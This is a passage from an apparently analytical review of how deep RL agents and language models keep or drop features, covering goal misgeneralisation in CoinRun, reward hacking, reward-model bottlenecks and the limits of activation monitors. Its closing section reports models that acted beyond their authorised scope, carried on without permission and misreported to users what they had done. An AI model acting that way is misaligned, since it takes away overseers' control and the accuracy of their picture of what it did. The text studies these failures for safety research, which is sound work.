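Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks with natural videos in the background, and on a simulated highway. They report that it handled the distractions substantially better than methods that reconstruct the image, which must encode the distractions to reproduce them. It also did better than contrastive methods, which learn by telling related observations from unrelated ones and tend to capture everything predictable. Good performance shows that the background did not mislead the agent, but not that the encoder discarded all information about it. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) found that the method's loss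 can let the encodings grow uncontrollably if nothing limits their size.

### What ordinary algorithms group together

Most agents train without a bisimulation loss. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) examines which states two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, learn to represent similarly. DQN trains a network to estimate the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and learns state values mainly to make those adjustments less noisy.

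Both algorithms learned to navigate a labyrinth, seen from above, where reaching the goal took six two-way choices. The networks had identical layers up to their outputs, and both solved the task consistently. The researchers recorded the activations for every location, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of locations. A similarity of 1 means two activation patterns point in the same direction.

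The study compared two ways of pairing locations. "Policy-symmetric" locations share the same best action, as in the π* abstraction. "MDP-symmetric" locations become equivalent once the actions are relabelled. In a 2×2 grid with the goal at the top right, for example, moving right from the top left reaches the goal, as does moving up from the bottom right. Bisimulation distinguishes these two cells because the same action has different results in them.

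After training, DQN's activations were similar for MDP-symmetric locations and much less similar for locations that shared only a best action. PPO showed the opposite pattern. Of all pairs of locations, 2.4% were MDP-symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also MDP-symmetric, so overlap between the groups could not explain PPO's result. But 62% of the MDP-symmetric pairs shared a best action, which accounts for some of the similarity between same-action locations in DQN.

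DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from data collected with its current policy. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, SARSA(n), which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. In a smaller labyrinth with four choices, SARSA(n)'s representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective is the main reason DQN's and PPO's representations differ.

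The results were less clear in other tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both algorithms had similar activations for states in which they chose the same action, but only DQN had similar activations for mirror-image states. In Pong, DQN's activations for mirror-image states were only slightly more similar than the baseline. PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

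In the labyrinth, MDP-symmetric locations also have equal values, so DQN may simply encode value. High similarity also does not show that a network has lost the distinction between two states, because similar activations can still differ, as they do within tight class clusters. The study also did not include a feature like the sign, which varies without affecting any reward. Its results do suggest that the guard might matter, because separating the permitted room from the forbidden one would help a network trained to estimate every action's value, but not one trained only to choose the best action.

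Halvagal and colleagues also tested how well networks trained on one Atari game learned another. Across six pairings of games, prior training raised DQN's mean score in five and PPO's in one. Many of the changes were small compared with the variation in scores, and DQN's score fell by half in the move from SpaceInvaders to Pong. The researchers describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation.

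A feature's usefulness for the task can affect what an agent represents more than how often the agent encounters the feature. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in a maze with a shortcut. A pink wall blocked the shortcut in some episodes and was absent in others. They measured sensitivity to the wall by comparing each neuron's activity at each location between the two kinds of episode.

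Early in training, the agents' sensitivity to the wall fell while they learned to encode their own position. It fell less in agents that saw the wall more often. Later, the agents that had encountered the open shortcut more often learned to use it more reliably, and they became more sensitive to the wall than the others. Part of this rise may be due to the agents' behaviour, because an agent that takes the shortcut approaches the same places from different directions.

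### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which, unlike in the labyrinth and the maze, another feature can stand in for the goal. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Reaching the coin always coincides with reaching the end of the level, so the distinction between them is redundant.

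Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

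An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

A little variety in the coin's position changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But no single amount of variety is enough for every task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents kept heading for the top right corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. The Waterbirds classifiers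 also relied on the background, even though 5% of their training images contradicted it.

Other kinds of variety did not help. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent, proposed that agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more diverse. CoinRun levels vary widely in layout and difficulty, but this variety does not separate the coin from the end of the level.

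Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, a goal it could identify by colour or shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks favour colour when colour and shape predict the same label.

These tests show which features the agents used, but an agent could represent the coin without pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they traced which pixels most affected the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

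The policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, had learned another goal, which was to keep moving right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it every time it got there, in 114 trials. The critic instead valued being at the wall. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stayed there. Parts of the same agent can therefore resolve a redundant distinction in different ways.

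None of these measurements shows whether the coin's position can be decoded from the hidden layers, but a probe could. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, to find out which concepts the agent represents. The equivalent test for CoinRun would train a probe to predict the coin's position in levels where it varies, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained copy of the agent.

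The 2023 paper on CoinRun also describes an agent trained with a method called ACE. This agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Unrewarded experience can therefore help if it includes cases where the two goals require different behavior. The result does not show that the standard agent represented the coin, because the ACE agent trained on data that the standard agent never saw.

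### A theorem about shortcuts

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a general account of such failures, which they call reward-induced manifold collapse. They divide the input into three parts: a true feature F, such as the logic of a mathematics problem; a shortcut S, which predicts the answer only in the training data; and noise.

Their theorem has two premises. First, once the shortcut S is known, the true feature F provides no further information about the reward R in training, so I(R;F|S) = 0. Second, the shortcut is much easier to learn. Chen and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of examples a network needs to learn a feature to a given accuracy, starting from random weights.

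They conclude that training on outcomes allows a representation T that depends almost entirely on S and still predicts the reward. For such a representation, I(T;F|S) is close to zero, and it is exactly zero if T depends only on S.

The screening premise alone implies that such a representation exists. If S contains everything needed to predict the reward, then a copy of S is sufficient and carries no information about F beyond what S provides. But a representation that copies both S and F predicts the reward equally well, so the premise does not rule it out.

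The second premise is meant to explain why training would lead a network to use the shortcut. The proof asserts that optimisation favours features that are easier to learn, but does not derive this from how gradient descent changes the weights. Experiments support the assertion in some cases. For example, Shah and colleagues trained networks that used one simple feature and none of the 49 complex ones. Yet a network can rely entirely on a shortcut and still represent the feature it doesn't use. Kirichenko and colleagues found this when they decoded 7s and 9s from networks that classified by another digit.

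The definition of difficulty also fits language models poorly, though they are the subject of the paper. Language models are already pretrained when reward training starts, so they may already represent F. In that case they don't need to learn F, and the question is whether reward training erases the existing representation.

Chen and colleagues use the information bottleneck objective to argue that training favours the simpler representation. They acknowledge that the objective is "a conceptual surrogate" and not the loss that developers minimise. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent implicitly penalises information, but measurements of ordinary networks have given conflicting results on whether it does.

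Even if the shortcut representation emerges and I(T;F|S) = 0, T can still carry information about F in the training data. As with a copy of A when permission is redundant, the loss appears only when F and S stop varying together.

A second theorem bounds the loss of a model that relies only on the shortcut. If the shortcut works in a fraction η of cases and the average loss in the remaining cases is at least δ, the model's average loss is at least (1 − η)·δ. For example, if η is 0.9 and δ is 2, the loss is at least 0.2. More data of the same kind doesn't change η, so it doesn't lower the bound. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the model uses the shortcut. CoinRun is a good example, because more levels with the coin at the end would not help, but including a small share of levels with the coin elsewhere did.

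### Mathematics with altered rules

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite 500 problems from the MATH benchmark with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. They kept the 472 that were solvable. The shortcut was to apply the usual rules from memory, and the true feature was the rule stated in the problem.

The table gives the accuracy of three language models under two kinds of reward, in percent and averaged over five runs. Outcome rewards depend only on the final answer, while process rewards score each step of the solution.

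| Model | Reward | Usual rules | Altered rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.01 | 38.14 | 29.87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.92 | 58.69 | 11.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.24 | 43.64 | 35.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.06 | 73.35 | 7.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.44 | 22.03 | 24.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.80 | 36.78 | 11.02 |

Process rewards and outcome rewards led to nearly the same accuracy on ordinary problems, but process rewards were better by 15 to 30 points when the rules were altered. Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one.

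Process rewards clearly outperform outcome rewards, but the results do not show that outcome rewards caused a collapse. The table has no figures for the models before reward training, so outcome rewards may have removed an ability to follow new rules or failed to add one. The problems with usual rules also never require the model to follow a changed rule. If training used only such problems, it included no rule changes, whereas the theorem concerns a true feature and a shortcut that both vary in training.

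Chen and colleagues also trained linear probes on problems that assigned symbols new meanings, such as "+" for multiplication. In the models trained on outcomes, the probes could identify the symbol from the first layer onwards, but their accuracy for the assigned operation was about chance in every layer. In the models trained on steps, accuracy for the operation rose markedly between layers 16 and 24.

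This result comes from a single run per model and is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.64% of the altered problems after outcome training, and an answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rule, so the model must have used the rule in many cases. Either the probes missed information encoded nonlinearly, or the problems used for probing differed too much from the others for the probe results to explain the errors.

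### Rewarding the intermediate steps

Chen and colleagues argue that process rewards have an advantage because a shortcut can produce the right answer but not a valid derivation. If every step earns a reward only when it is correct, a model that relies on the shortcut loses reward at the intermediate steps, so it is no longer among the best solutions. Their proof depends heavily on the assumption that the shortcut cannot generate valid steps, because a shortcut that could also produce convincing steps would remain among the best solutions.

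Process rewards expand what counts as relevant in the information bottleneck beyond the final answer to include everything the agent needs to get each step right. For example, a developer could reward the file-managing agent for a step in which it correctly reports whether the owner has given permission. The agent would then have to represent permission at that step. It might still ignore the report when it moves the file, unless the reward also depends on whether the action follows from the report.

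The method also depends on the verifier that checks the steps, which is usually another trained model and may have learned its own shortcuts. Chen and colleagues argue that this is tolerable as long as the agent and the verifier fail in different ways, and they suggest combining several verifiers. But if the agent and the verifier both treat a matching task as proof of permission, the step reward cannot correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues also note that checking each step is expensive, and difficult in fields where the correct steps are ambiguous.

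### Predicting more than the reward

An auxiliary loss can also make a representation retain more, by training the network to predict something besides the best action or the expected reward. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) describes a simple version. An encoder turns each image into a representation T, one extra module predicts the next representation from the current one and the agent's action, and another predicts the reward from the next representation.

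These losses do not necessarily preserve information about permission. In the version of the robot's world without the guard, a representation containing only the robot's location perfectly predicts both the reward and its own next value. The network never has to predict the sign, because the representation omits it.

Encoding permission does lower the loss for predicting or reconstructing the image, because the sign is part of the image and a representation that omits permission could only guess what the sign shows. Zhang and colleagues avoid this kind of loss because it makes an agent waste capacity on encoding clouds. But because the loss depends on everything in the image, it also preserves distinctions that nobody thought to reward.

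That protection is weakest for small details. If the sign covers only a few pixels, leaving it out barely raises the loss, and a network with limited capacity may drop it, as Bal's toy model dropped its least important features. An agent trained to predict the next image may also forget the owner's answer before it reaches the room. If the answer appears only once, at the start of an episode, and nothing visible later depends on it, remembering it doesn't improve the agent's predictions.

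## Language models and their reward models

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge and varied collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, has an enormous number of targets instead of a single label or reward, and almost any distinction in a text helps predict some later token. If an owner refuses a request early in a story, words like "sorry" and "anyway" become more likely pages later. Even the number of spaces after a full stop helps, because a writer who types two will probably do it again. A digit in a random serial number that the text never repeats might be one of the few details that don't help at all.

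But permission can be only very weakly relevant to predicting tokens. Suppose it affects one token in 10,000, and knowing it reduces the log loss on that token by 1 bit. The average reduction is 0.0001 bits per token. Under the information bottleneck objective, carrying a full copy of permission at every token would be worthwhile only if β were above 10,000. Ordinary pretraining has no penalty on information, so even this small reduction favors learning permission. The network may still fail to learn it if capacity is limited or if easier features lower the loss faster.

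Varied text also separates features that occur together in a narrower task. The file-managing agent may only ever see owners permit the moves its task requires, but stories, emails and legal disputes include owners who refuse sensible requests and agree to foolish ones.

### Compression during pretraining

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe pretraining as lossy compression and measure it on the information plane. Ordinary binning is impractical for networks this large, so they use a softer version. They scale each activation vector to length 1, compare it with 100 random directions, and divide its weight among them, giving more to the closer ones. Averaging these weights over many tokens gives a probability distribution whose entropy, H(T), measures how widely the activations spread. Repeating the calculation separately for each input token gives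 H(T|X), and subtracting this from H(T) gives I(X;T). Grouping by the following token instead gives I(T;Y).

Conklin and colleagues measured I(X;T) and I(T;Y) in copies of OLMo2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved during training, using 10,000 samples of web text. Both quantities rose at first. Around the time the prediction loss levelled off, I(X;T) began to fall while I(T;Y) held steady, much as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported for their small networks. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the 1-billion version never compressed much, and the researchers conclude that small models have difficulty compressing. Size is not the only factor. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The researchers attribute the larger model's behaviour to too little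 training data.

The paper calls a model optimally compressed when I(T;Y)/I(X;T) is close to 1, and acknowledges that this standard is looser than the true bottleneck curve. In the earlier example where Y equals A with probability 0.95 or 0.85, even the minimal sufficient representation carries 2 bits of information about the input and 0.552 bits about the target, a ratio of only 0.28.

The measurements also cover little of the context. X is the current token or a run of at most four tokens, because most longer runs occur only once in the data. The activations depend on all the earlier text, so they may contain information about a refusal a page earlier that this version of I(X;T) does not count. Across 47 open models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. This connects compression of local text with general ability, but does not show which distant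 details a model keeps.

### A valley in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured compression across layers instead of over training. For each prompt, they calculated how the variation among its tokens' activations is divided among perpendicular directions. If direction i has a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Four tokens with equally long, perpendicular activations have an entropy of 2 bits, and four identical activations have an entropy of zero.

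In Pythia models, which predict text from left to right, entropy dropped in the middle layers. The drop grew during training and was larger in bigger models. BERT, which sees the words on both sides of a gap, kept high entropy throughout. An image model that predicts patches in order also showed the drop, while four other image transformers did not. The cause therefore seems to be predicting in sequence rather than anything specific to language.

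Skean and colleagues also tested the activations of every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the last layer by between 2% and 16% on average. The last layer appears to specialise in predicting the next token, so a researcher who probes only that layer may underestimate what a language model represents.

A layer with low entropy can still preserve distinctions. If the four shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, but the activations still vary in four independent directions and a linear probe could separate all four tokens. Entropy also rises again after the valley in the middle layers. Later layers compute everything from the middle ones and cannot restore information that those have lost, so the rise suggests that the middle layers kept the distinctions. The tasks in this study mostly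 concern the general content of a text, so good performance on them does not show that a middle layer makes a single refusal easy to read.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models keep broad categories while losing finer distinctions within them. It compares more than 40 models with categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people judged how typical each of 1,049 items was of its category. The experiments covered 34 categories. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

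The researchers sorted each model's activations for the items into clusters with k-means. The clusters agreed fairly well with the human categories, scoring about 0.55 on average in each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models matched human ratings of how typical each item is of its category less well. To test this, the researchers checked whether the activations for more typical items were closer to those for the category's name. In the input layer, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most models that generate text and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality.

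Shani and colleagues measured the trade-off by adding the information needed to specify an item's cluster to the spread within clusters. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, and the researchers concluded that language models compress aggressively at the expense of meaning. But the comparison favours the models' clusters by construction, because k-means chooses clusters that keep the spread small, whereas the human categories were fixed in advance without regard to any model's activations.

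The clustering also discards detail, because it replaces each item's activations with a cluster number. A weak correlation with typicality shows only that one kind of distance matches human ratings poorly, so a trained probe might still recover typicality from the same activations.

### Recoverable text, hard-to-read features

These measurements of compression are compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, because the measures are coarse. Conklin's method gives nearly the same weights to two activation vectors that point in almost the same direction, even though the vectors are distinct in exact arithmetic.

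The separation between two prompts' activations can be small. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from books, web pages and code. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations at the last token was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They also took ten prompts with very similar activations, added every possible next token to each, and found no identical activations among more than 343 billion pairs. They did not separately test the harder case for permission, in which one word changes long before the end of the prompt. The theorem covers that case but does not predict the size of the difference.

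The researchers also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. To find the first token, it runs the model on candidates until one produces the observed activations. It keeps that token, tries candidates for the second, and continues to the end. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

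SIPIT needs the activations at every position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt one position at a time takes at most about a million trials. With only the last position's activations, an exhaustive search would cover about 10⁹⁴ prompts. The theorem guarantees that the last position's activations identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering it to future work. Mutual information with the prompt is therefore the same in both cases, even though far less of it is usable in practice when only the last position is available.

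According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), transformers are invertible on actual text but not when their inputs can be any list of numbers. The practical question is whether someone can find the inverse.

Even a perfect inverse of a representation only recovers the prompt. Someone must still work out whether a request, a later correction and a general rule together give permission. A probe is useful when the network has already computed that answer and encoded it in a form the probe can read. Nikolaou and colleagues are right that a failed probe does not prove the information is missing. But the network's later layers also have limited computing power, and they may be no better than the probe at extracting whether permission was given.

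### What can change after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on examples of good answers, and then on rewards for answers people prefer. This post-training further narrows the training target. A distinction that helped the model predict the text of a novel may not affect the reward for a helpful answer. The model could then erase the distinction, weaken it, or keep it without using it.

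Crosscoders are one tool for telling these outcomes apart. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes how they jointly encode the activations of two related models, such as a model before and after post-training. A crosscoder learns a shared list of features and assigns each feature a direction in each model. Investigators can then sort the features by comparing their two directions.

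If the vector for permission has length 1 before post-training and 0.2 afterwards, post-training has weakened the feature. If the vector has length 1 in both models but the two vectors are perpendicular, post-training has changed the feature's direction without removing it. A probe fitted to the original model would then fail on the new one, so researchers need to fit a new probe before concluding that post-training erased the feature.

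Two studies compared models before and after further training, though neither tracked a specific unrewarded feature. Conklin and colleagues measured preference information, meaning how well activations distinguish answers people preferred from answers they rejected. Skean and colleagues measured the entropy within prompts. One of their comparisons used versions of Llama 3 adapted to produce representations of whole texts, and another used Qwen 2.5-Math, a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra mathematical training that included worked solutions.

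| Models compared | Measure | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained and post-trained | Preference information | Higher |
| Gemma 3, pretrained and post-trained | Preference information | Higher |
| Earlier Gemma models | Preference information | No significant pattern |
| Llama 3, adapted without labels | Entropy within prompts | Higher |
| Llama 3, adapted further with labels | Entropy within prompts | Lower |
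| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 2.5-Math | Entropy within prompts | Higher |

Where the preference results were clear, post-training made a rewarded distinction easier to detect. Conklin and colleagues also found that it could do this while hardly changing the total information about the input. They suggest that pretraining determines most of the compression and post-training changes which information the model contains. Entropy rose in some cases and fell in others, so further training does not always compress representations, at least by this measure.

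Both adapted versions of Llama 3 became less sensitive to small changes in the text, such as swapped characters. This is usually desirable, because typing errors rarely matter. But changing one letter can also reverse the meaning, as in "you may now move the file" and "you may not move the file", so a general gain in robustness is not enough to establish that a model preserved a safety-relevant distinction. Skean and colleagues did not test pairs like this, so their result does not show that such models confuse them.

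None of these comparisons demonstrates erasure. They show that some rewarded information becomes stronger and that the geometry of activations changes.

### Testing whether a language model uses a feature

To test whether post-training has changed how a model uses a feature, researchers need to intervene on that feature in the model both before and after post-training. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) illustrate half of this comparison in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, and trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would eventually reach the right answer.

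The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of a layer's activations. They then set the most important 1% to zero in one layer at a time. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Setting random activations to zero left accuracy at 74.6%. In the one layer they tested on other tasks, setting the most important activations to zero reduced performance on reasoning much more than on recalling facts.

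So these activations represent the chance of success, and the model's reasoning depends on them in some way. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. The selected activations may overlap with unusually large ones, and removing those could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. Researchers would need to compare the trained model with its pretrained version to tell whether reinforcement learning created this dependence or it already existed. Running the same test for permission would require prompts in which permission varies separately from the task, a new probe for each model, and an intervention to see whether each model's actions change.

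### Putting a bottleneck in the reward model

The preferences used in post-training usually reach a language model through a second network, the reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. It is typically a language model that outputs a single number. Developers then train the original language model to produce responses that score well.

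A language model can learn to earn high scores without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives length as an example. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which are often long, so a reward model may learn to reward length.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to prevent this by adding a variational bottleneck of the kind Alemi and colleagues developed. One part of the reward model turns each response x into a noisy representation S, and another part, g, calculates the score from S alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that training maximises for each comparison, averaged over the noise:

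log σ(g(S₁) − g(S₂)) − β·(D[p(S|x₁) ‖ ψ(S)] + D[p(S|x₂) ‖ ψ(S)]).

Here x₁ is the preferred response and x₂ the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. The first term rewards correct predictions of the preference. The other two penalise representations that differ from a fixed distribution ψ, which limits the information in S. In this objective, β multiplies the compression terms, so a larger β means stronger compression, the reverse of the earlier convention.

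The bottleneck removes response length from the representation S only under certain conditions. If people prefer the longer response 60% of the time, length carries 0.029 bits of information about the preference. If they prefer longer responses only because they contain more detail, length adds no information once S encodes detail, and dropping it improves the objective. If people also like length for its own sake, length is weakly relevant, and a weak compression penalty will leave it in place. If length and detail always coincide in the training data, the objective does not favour detail, the intended feature, over length.

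The same calculation shows how the bottleneck could remove something important. Suppose that in 2% of comparisons, exactly one response is harmful, people always prefer the other, and no other feature helps predict their choice. Recording which responses are harmful then adds 0.02 bits of information about the preference and 0.16 bits about the two responses. In the exact theory, a full record is worth keeping only if β is below about 0.12. For a feature that decides half of all comparisons in the same way, the threshold is about 0.31. Between these values, a full record of the common feature is worth keeping, but a full record of harm is not.

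If S contains no information about harm, the score cannot depend on harm. Harm is then irrelevant to the task of a language model trained on those scores, even though the people who compared the responses cared about it. The language model may still represent harm from pretraining, but this reward does not encourage it to use that information.

Miao and colleagues also found that when a language model had optimised the reward too far, its responses tended to be outliers in the representation S compared with ordinary responses. Developers could use these outliers as a warning that reward hacking has begun. However, a response that differs only in features missing from S will not stand out. The correlation between outliers and over-optimisation also does not identify which features the bottleneck removed, which requires looking inside the reward model.

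### Finding features in a reward model

Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector T as a sum of learned directions,

T ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. Training allows only a few features to be active at once. Investigators interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

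A feature's effect on a reward model's score is unusually simple to calculate if the model computes the score by multiplying its final activations by a list of weights w. Feature i, with strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then contributes fᵢ·(w·dᵢ) to the score. For example, a feature with strength 2 and w·dᵢ = −0.5 lowers the score by 1. *reward-lens* (2026) uses w·dᵢ, called reward alignment, to find features that raise or lower the reward. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, looks for such features in a reward model with 7 billion parameters. One aim is to check that the model rewards qualities such as honesty and does not reward deception or flattery.

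*SAFER* (2025) applies the method to safety. The researchers give a reward model pairs of responses from a safety dataset and record which features are active in each. They select the features that differ most between preferred and rejected responses, have GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and treat those with the highest rating as safety features. They then use these features to poison or clean the preference data, to test whether the features matter for what a reward model learns.

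SAFER's first step is good at finding features related to the preference labels. It would probably miss a safety feature that varied independently of the labels, because that feature would be about equally active in preferred and rejected responses. For example, if permission played no part in people's choices, this step would give no reason to select a permission feature, even if the reward model represented permission clearly.

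Sparse autoencoders also lose information. *reward-lens* notes that their features leave a small part of the variation in reward unexplained. The usual training loss measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, so omitting a feature that explains little of their variance barely raises the loss. Lampinen and colleagues showed that such a feature can still control a network's output. A feature missing from the autoencoder may therefore still be present in the reward model.

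*SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, builds a lightweight reward model from the sparse autoencoder features of an existing language model. This approach relies on the language model already representing much of what people's preferences depend on, as one would expect if that information is relevant to the pretraining task.

### Features before and after the bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla used sparse autoencoders to examine what a bottleneck removes from a reward model. They trained reward models on safety-oriented preference data with different values of β, then trained one autoencoder on the activations just before the bottleneck and another on those just after it, and tracked which features survived.

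Spurious features disappeared completely, and safety-relevant features became weaker. Ordinary reward models had a higher average score than the best model with a bottleneck on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model rates the better of two responses higher. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck distils important safety concepts but produces a specialised safety judge that is worse at assessing preferences in general.

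ICML, a machine learning conference, lists the abstract for 2026 but does not specify whether the work is part of the main programme or a workshop. The abstract does not identify the models or give the β values or benchmark scores, so it is unclear how much the safety features weakened or how far performance fell.

Without more detail, the complete disappearance of spurious features could mean either that S contains no information about them or only that the second autoencoder did not assign them a feature. A probe for response length, trained on S and tested on new responses, would help distinguish these possibilities.

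Weakening matters more here than in an ordinary network because a variational bottleneck adds noise. Suppose a safety feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has the same standard deviation. S then carries 0.5 bits about the feature. If the feature's standard deviation falls to 0.3 while the noise stays the same, S carries only 0.06 bits. In a network without noise, a later layer could recover the weakened feature by amplifying it, but here that would amplify the noise as well. Some reward models with bottlenecks run without the noise after training, which would make the feature easier to recover, but the part that calculates the score would still have learned from the noisy version.

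The training data may explain why general performance suffered. In safety-oriented comparisons, many preferences depend on harmfulness and few on features such as the elegance of a proof. A bottleneck should therefore keep information about harmfulness even when it compresses enough to remove many other useful features. RewardBench covers conversation and reasoning as well as safety, so losing those features would lower the average score even if the model still recognised harmful responses well. With a dataset of mostly ordinary requests, the same penalty could instead remove the features needed for rare safety cases.

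## Safety-relevant distinctions and monitors that read activations

Safety can depend on distinctions that may not affect the task reward. An agent can complete a task with an authorised or an unauthorised action and receive the same reward. A rater who doesn't check the facts will reward a language model's answer whether it is true or merely convincing. A network trained without harmful requests has had no opportunity to learn how they differ from merely unusual ones.

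In 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could carry on with a task without asking for permission and had become less likely to stop before finishing a task.

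That behaviour alone does not show whether the model failed to represent the distinction or represented it without using it. More reports of such behaviour would not help. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded the scope of its instructions. It records the instruction, the agent's observed process and the unauthorised action, but not the model's activations.

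A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a safety-relevant distinction is available to it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cyber tasks. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In those runs, the distinction between in-scope and out-of-scope actions was clearly available to the model. When no such reasoning appears, it remains unclear whether the distinction was available.

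### The argument for concern

The worry that training removes safety distinctions rests on four premises:

1. The best representation under the information bottleneck objective drops distinctions that the target does not depend on.
2. Training brings a network close to that representation.
3. The training target does not depend on the safety distinction.
4. A monitor cannot read from a layer what the layer has lost.

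If all four premises hold, a monitor that reads the layer cannot detect the distinction it was built for. But for each kind of distinction, at least one premise fails or is doubtful.

| Distinction | Weakest premise | What remains of the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Training comes close to the optimum | Training often makes the feature harder to read |
| Weakly relevant | The target does not depend on the distinction | Limited capacity or an easier feature may crowd it out |
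| Redundant | The optimum drops the distinction | The network may learn only the other feature |
| Absent | The optimum drops the distinction | Nobody knows how the network will encode the first example |

If a safety-relevant distinction is unrelated to the task, an optimal information bottleneck representation discards it, leaving nothing for a monitor to read. It is less certain that training produces such a representation. In Hermann and Lampinen's image networks, for example, irrelevant features became harder to read but did not disappear.

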